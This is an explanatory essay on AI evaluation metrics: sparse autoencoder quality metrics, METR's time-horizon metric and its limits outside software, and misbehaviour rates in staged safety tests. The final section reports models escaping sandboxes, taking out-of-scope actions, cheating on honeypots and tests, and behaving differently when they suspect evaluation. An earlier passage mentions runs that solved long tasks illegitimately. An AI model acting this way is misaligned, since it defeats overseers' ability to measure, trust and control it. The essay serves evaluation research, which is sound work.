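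Two measures then give an SAE's true quality. One pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The other checks whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn the 4,096 most common features and used the remaining features as a control. The table gives Spearman correlations between the metrics and the average cosine similarity.

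| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, common features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP, common features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features, as a control (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked quality fairly well, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on common features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting was unrelated to quality for the features it should measure, but moderately related to it for features the SAEs were not expected to learn.

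At its standard setting, SCR has a seemingly acceptable correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in one or two latents, while SCR removes ten. The other latents it removes may carry information that the probe uses. Removing hundreds would do more damage, which would fit the negative correlations in the last two columns.

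Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data. SCR's correlation with quality was 0.90 when the strength of active features varied more, 0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active one and a half times as often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range from 0.90 to −0.10 is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. The low rank of the perfect SAE is a more serious problem, because the choice of sample can't account for it.

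Reconstruction error separates SAEs more clearly than any other metric, but it may not show how well they recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on simpler artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as they made the features overlap more, a design called Matching Pursuit got better at reconstruction but worse at recovering the features.

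### Broken and partly random autoencoders

A metric should at least score a broken SAE worse than an intact one. In one test on a real language model, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction. Another test replaced the whole SAE with random weights but kept the number of active latents the same.

| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretation | SCR, 10 latents | RAVEL, overall |
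|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder did not affect their scores. A researcher who followed the audit and relied on sae-probes alone would miss this fault, which SCR detected. Like the accuracy of reward models, SCR can identify a failure even though it is a poor guide to which of several working systems is best.

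Korznikov and colleagues used less drastic baselines, in which part of the SAE is random and the rest is trained. One version freezes the decoder's directions at random values, and another freezes the encoder's. A third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

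| SAE | Variation captured | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found real features.

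The second conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong a word for how the baselines compare with trained SAEs. In the paper's significance tests, trained SAEs beat the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, with only three training runs each. The frozen decoder's good result on sparse probing is unsurprising, since that metric ignores the decoder and the encoder was still trained.

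The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to a trained SAE overall, is much less random than it sounds. If a random start and a true feature are perpendicular, a direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts true feature satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a great deal about a given feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of containing a direction very close to that feature.

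The results also show that RAVEL's ability to distinguish trained SAEs from random ones depends on the language model and layer. In one baseline for Llama-3-8B, the SAE captured none of the variation in the activations and scored 0.5 on sparse probing, the same as guessing. Its RAVEL score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The gap in RAVEL scores between trained and random SAEs was much wider on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the metric's good performance there does not carry over to Llama.

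### Practical tasks

Another way to work around the lack of ground truth is to test whether SAEs help with a task that people care about. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on the original activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe early advantages for SAEs that disappeared once they found a strong ordinary method to compare against.

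*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an attempt to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The team trained probes on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a chatbot's refusals) and tested them on others. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

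The team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results, but did not call SAEs useless. SAE probes had helped them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, though they thought they could have found the differences in other ways.

Poor performance on a task does not show that an SAE has found the wrong features. An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, while an SAE learns without labels. Smith and colleagues also point out that the language model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a faithful SAE would have no latent for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar gap on artificial data, where ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 and the best SAEs about 0.88. Every feature is known to exist in that data, so the gap must come from the SAEs rather than from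 missing concepts.

### From synthetic data to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is relevant to real language models because it reproduces patterns already known from them. In both, ordinary probes beat SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit has good reconstruction but poor latents. However, some of the evidence about Matryoshka SAEs in real models comes from SAEBench metrics, including SCR. The argument is partly circular if SCR scores help to justify the artificial data, which is then used to show that SCR is unreliable. It is not fully circular, because Matryoshka SAEs also do better on sparse probing in real models.

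The artificial data also represents every concept as a direction, which may be wrong for some concepts in real models. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so these values can't be set correctly in the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where some concepts may not be.

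This reasoning works less well for metrics, because a metric might fail on artificial data only because some detail of the data is unrealistic. TPP had a correlation of only 0.18 with quality on the main dataset when Chanin included the broken and perfect SAEs, but 0.65 to 0.77 on the three variants, so an audit based on any of the variants would have given TPP a higher rating. TPP with 500 latents looked best on artificial data, with a correlation of 0.60, but on a real model its score fell throughout training. The two settings are not really equivalent, since 500 latents were 12% of the artificial SAEs and under 2% of the real ones.

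Studies can disagree about which SAE design is best even on a benchmark whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features of SynthSAEBench best, but Matryoshka came last of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. The two teams used different training settings and different formulas for recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also included TopK, which came first, but this does not fully explain the difference, because Matryoshka also lost to BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which it had beaten in the other study.

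Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as a product of artificial data, because partly random TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. But those scores come from the metrics they had just shown to be insufficient, so TopK may well recover real features better even if the metrics don't show it.

SCR and TPP failed tests on artificial data, and their scores also fell during training on a real model, which strengthens the case against them. Sparse probing passed both kinds of test. Automated interpretation and RAVEL have passed the tests on real models, but they can't be tested on artificial activations because they need real text or a working language model.

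## The time horizon metric outside software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a metric called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The unit is easy for people outside the field to understand. METR measures the horizon mainly on software tasks, but forecasters and journalists often apply it to work in general.

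### From human hours to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and have no prior knowledge of the project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took three people 30, 60 and 120 minutes counts as a 60-minute task. Where reliable timings are missing, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

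The model then attempts each task six times, usually with a program checking the result. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. Desai and colleagues used nearly the same formula for benchmark questions, but they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. METR assumes that the logarithm of human time is the difficulty.

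Suppose a model completes 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks. The log-odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), fall from 1.21 to −1.21 over four doublings of task length, so the slope β is about 0.6 per doubling. The log-odds reach zero, a 50% chance of success, after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is 2 hours. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies to 2-hour tasks overall, not to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

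### The original tasks and their successors

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the metric with 170 tasks, which took people from one second to 16 hours. Sixty-six were very short steps in software work, 97 came from HCAST, a set of mostly longer software tasks, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning research problems. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the results carried over to real software work, within five years models would do many software tasks that take a person a month.

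There were few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. A success rate of 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a developer could appear to take the lead by doing well on a few of them.

METR adopted a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131. The method was the same and the tasks were of the same general kind, so the recent growth rate depended noticeably on the choice of tasks even within software.

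The strongest models then outgrew the new set as well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that there are few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Small decisions in the analysis also affect long horizons more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

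Cheating is another problem with long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR risk report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had not solved the task legitimately. METR looks for such runs before it publishes a horizon, but anyone who copies the metric and relies only on the automatic score would count them as successes.

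In November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

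### Nine other kinds of score

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the software trend was an exception. It used existing benchmarks of competitive programming, repairs to real software, mathematics contests, science questions, computer use, video understanding and robot control, as well as data on Tesla's driving software.

Few of these sources recorded how long people took, so METR used substitutes. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, it used annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take. For questions about videos, it used the length of the video, and for Tesla, drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to intervene. Where a benchmark had published only a total score for each model, METR assumed a spread of task lengths and calculated which horizon would produce that total. It considered the result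 for any single benchmark noisy.

Horizons differed greatly between domains. In science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On OSWorld and WebArena, where a model operates ordinary software and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, even though the tasks are simple. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people complete about 73% of the OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. On some other tasks horizons are longer, because models can search in moments a text that a person would need days to read.

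Growth rates varied less than the horizons themselves. Horizons in the science, mathematics and programming group doubled every two to six months, and those for computer use were much shorter but grew at a similar rate. Driving was the exception, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months.

Agreement between the growth rates is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. Nearly all of the benchmarks use short, self-contained problems with answers that a program can check, and developers train models intensively on such problems. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the benchmarks vary the trait much more than the method. A common growth rate supports extending the trend to another domain where a program can check the answers, but it is little evidence about work that someone has to judge.

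On some benchmarks, the time horizon is hardly meaningful. Questions about long videos were scarcely harder for models than questions about short ones, so β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, was close to zero. When β is that low, a small improvement in success rate produces a large change in the horizon. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 55%, its horizon grows by about a quarter when β is 0.6, but sixteenfold when β is 0.05. Before using the metric in a new domain, it is therefore sensible to check whether longer tasks are harder for the models.

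### Passing tests and passing review

Even within software, a model's success rate depends on who judges the work. Automatic tests check whether code behaves correctly in certain cases, but maintainers also have to read, extend and repair the code. In an early METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to accept without changes.

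METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison with actual maintainers and easier tasks. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told who had written any of the changes.

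The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

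METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which is based on 47 changes and has a margin of about 13 points either way. Across that range, the adjusted gap runs from 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but the published error understates the uncertainty in its size. The adjustment also assumes that inconsistent reviewers reject good machine-written code as often as good human code.

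The maintainers' comments also show differences between models that the tests did not detect. GPT-5's changes were of poor quality more often than those by Anthropic's models, so two models with similar test scores could leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of work.

It is unclear whether review also slows the trend. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one project, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

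METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. But a horizon based on tests alone would have overstated the length of task the models could complete if maintainers had to accept the code at the first attempt.

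### Whose hours the metric counts

The human times used to calculate the horizon also depend on who did the work. METR compares its contractors to a new employee or freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. For such work, a 2-hour horizon would correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. A manager who reads the horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work would greatly overestimate what the model can do.

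*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how errors in the human times affect the results. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates a task's length, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

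If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the ratio between two models' horizons and the overall trend stay the same. An error that grows with task length does affect the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look too short and understate the recent growth in horizons. The published data are not sufficient to test this.

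The metric also assumes that tasks that take humans longer are more difficult for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

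Part of the past growth in horizons may therefore have been unusually easy, because models were crossing the flat stretch. Growth need not slow down now, since today's leading models passed 30 minutes long ago and their horizons have kept growing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much. Fithian's result shows that this objection can also apply to time horizons, because a model with a 4-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a 2-hour horizon, even though the tasks take humans twice as long.

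### Checkable and open-ended work

METR thinks the trend partly generalises. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The original study of software tasks offers some support for this view. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate to cleaner ones. However, even the messier tasks had to be automatically scorable, so they were still much tidier than most jobs.

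Critics think this selection also affects the trend. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a program can supply immediately for a mathematical answer or a piece of code. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so developers have much less to train on.

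Their first evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, loosely defined tasks. Frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. METR's November update reports similarly poor results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a gap at one date, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would take at least two rounds of the same open-ended tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs. Scoring papers only as accepted or rejected could also hide steady improvement, as exact-match scoring did in arithmetic. Rating how much work each paper still needs would show progress sooner.

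Records from inside AI companies come closer to ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

| Human time for the task | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

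Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two figures for each month gives a rough horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's estimates for the leading models, but the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the same curves give only 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so whether the growth rate matches METR's trend depends on how reliable the agent has to be.

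Each of these curves is based on two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Success also varied greatly with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs trained models.

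Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

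The ratios of 33 and 41 rely on an estimate. Naam derived the METR side from the models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, so errors in that conversion affect the ratios. The 80% threshold is also hard to meet on real work. If a fifth of all delegated tasks fail because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to a file, no task length reaches 80%, however able the model is. Naam's conclusion about the level of the horizons is still well supported, since the completion rates in OpenAI's own figures are hard to reconcile with horizons of many hours on its researchers' work.

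### Forecasts that need the level, the slope or neither

Judgements about what a model can do now depend on the length of its time horizon. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with a day's work needs to know the horizon for its own tasks, at the reliability it requires. METR's headline figure is a poor substitute, because the domain, the reviewer, the worker's familiarity with the project and the required success rate can each change the horizon severalfold. For the best public models in early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and about 1.5 hours at 80%.

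Claims that progress is speeding up depend on how fast time horizons grow. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year after the move to Time Horizon 1.1, compared with threefold before 2024. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor would not affect this comparison, but a change in the mix of tasks could.

Forecasting when models will reach a given time horizon requires both the current horizon and the doubling time. Growing from a horizon of 59 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. The table shows how long that would take under different assumptions, starting from early 2025.

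| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 0.6 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 12 years |
| Ten times shorter | 6.3 years | 3.6 years | 18 years |
| A hundred times shorter | 8.2 years | 4.7 years | 23 years |

If the slope transfers, correcting a level that is ten times too high delays the forecast date by one or two years, whereas a slope that fails to transfer can delay it by a decade. Defenders of the trend can therefore accept very different levels across domains, and the argument over open-ended work matters more to them than the argument over human times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 describes a rapid path to superintelligence, calling METR's metric the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. That use depends on the slope holding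 for all of AI research, including the parts that nobody can check automatically.

Extrapolating from the slope can also produce forecasts that are too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend, starting from a horizon of about five hours, implied a little under 20, and Cotra raised the forecast in case growth had accelerated. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. The jump is uncertain because the interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide, but METR soon reported that it could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

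Some forecasts use neither number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This estimate does not need a time horizon, but it raises the same question about less clearly defined research. Kapoor and colleagues' forecast for society depends even less on a time horizon, because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

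## Misbehaviour rates in staged tests and in real use

A misbehaviour rate describes how often a model does something its developer or user would not want, such as breaking into a computer system without permission, whereas a time horizon describes what a model can do. Most published rates come from staged tests, in which evaluators place the model in an invented situation. As with any other metric, the test scenarios may differ from those in real use. A newer difficulty is that the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which an image classifier can't do.

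### Rates as weighted averages

A misbehaviour rate is an average over the scenarios that the evaluators chose. If scenario 1 makes up a share w₁ of the trials and the model misbehaves in a share r₁ of them, and so on, then

rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In an invented example, model X misbehaves in 20% of runs in scenario A, where the task is impossible, and in 0.1% of runs in scenario B, where the task is routine. Model Y misbehaves in 5% of runs in scenario A and 1% in scenario B.

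| Model | Scenario A | Scenario B | Equal mix | A is 1% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% | 0.30% |
| Y | 5% | 1% | 3.00% | 1.04% |

Model X misbehaves about 10% of the time in a test that mixes the scenarios equally, but only about 0.3% of the time in real use if scenario A makes up 1% of that use. The ranking also changes, because Y misbehaves less than a third as often as X in the test but more than three times as often in use.

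A similar pattern appears in published results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes staged scenarios that the company built after its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In the first, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer but can do so only by going outside the permitted scope. In the second, the model can finish a coding task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated environment. The table gives the share of runs with a severely harmful action in the first scenario and the share with an attempted escape in the second.

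| Claude model | Capture the flag | Sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models across all the scenarios, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. In a mix of the sandbox scenario and capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 has the higher overall rate only if the exercises make up more than a sixth of the runs. The right mix is unknown, because Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real use. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor adapts each scenario to draw out misbehaviour.

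### When a test finds nothing

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. It is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A model that never misbehaves in 3,000 trials therefore has a rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A rate just under that bound would still produce almost a thousand cases of misbehaviour in a million uses.

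The bound holds only for the mix of scenarios in the test. If scenario A made up 1% of the 3,000 trials, it came up 30 times, and the misbehaviour rate in that scenario could still be as high as 10%. If scenario A was missing, the test provides no evidence about it. Running 30 prompts a hundred times each also gives much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different prompts, because the repeated runs are not independent samples of what users ask.

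Anthropic's third scenario produced zeros of this kind. It was a simplified version of an earlier incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models carried out the simulated attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the scenario can detect a model that would attack. The error bar on the variant's rate, from 26% to 52%, implies about 50 runs. If each production model had as many, its true rate in this scenario could still be up to about 6%.

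Calculating an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate from a count of zero also assumes that the evaluators would have noticed any misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor for cheating against examples that people had found by hand, and still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches only 60% of cases, zero detections in 3,000 trials put the upper limit at about 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

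### Fewer violations, more suspicion

In November 2026, Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means little, but the drop from Mythos 5 is very large. The absolute rates are less informative than this drop because they depend on the test. Mythos 5's rate was 59% in Anthropic's other sandbox test, which counted attempts to cross the boundary in tasks that could not be finished any other way.

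Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such findings as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee AI systems.

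Suppose, for illustration, that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, leaving 4% of scenarios in which the model was not suspicious. Given the overall violation rate of 3.1%, its rate in those scenarios could be anywhere from zero, if it broke the rules only when suspicious, to about 78%, if it broke them only when unsuspicious. Both extremes are unlikely, but both are consistent with the overall rate.

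The 96% counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it believed this or acted on it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document it publishes about a new model, gives a stricter figure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the published misbehaviour rates upwards or downwards.

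### Why suspicion can bias a rate in either direction

A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may follow the rules more carefully than usual, which makes the measured misbehaviour rate too low. But a model that thinks the scenario is fake may decide that a harmful action has no victims, which makes the rate too high. An agent might also mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning it would heed in ordinary work.

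Experimental evidence supports the first effect. Anthropic's alignment tests of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misbehaviour rate of 0%. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention might also have disturbed other things in the model, so 8% isn't necessarily its rate in real use. OpenAI cites Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as models whose awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

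In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

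Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across all the honeypots, a third of the rate for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, the honeypot results greatly overstate the difference between them. The work took a couple of days, the added sentence was tested on only one honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

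OpenAI found a bias in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared staged safety tests with comparable decisions in production, meaning real use by customers or staff. In both, an agent on a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in production, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

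That pattern could have arisen because the staged situations were harder, so an experiment that changes only the prompt is more informative. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the true objective of the test raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false objective lowered the rate. peralice's sentence also named what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. This doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 hardly reacted, so the effect of suspicion evidently has to be measured for each model.

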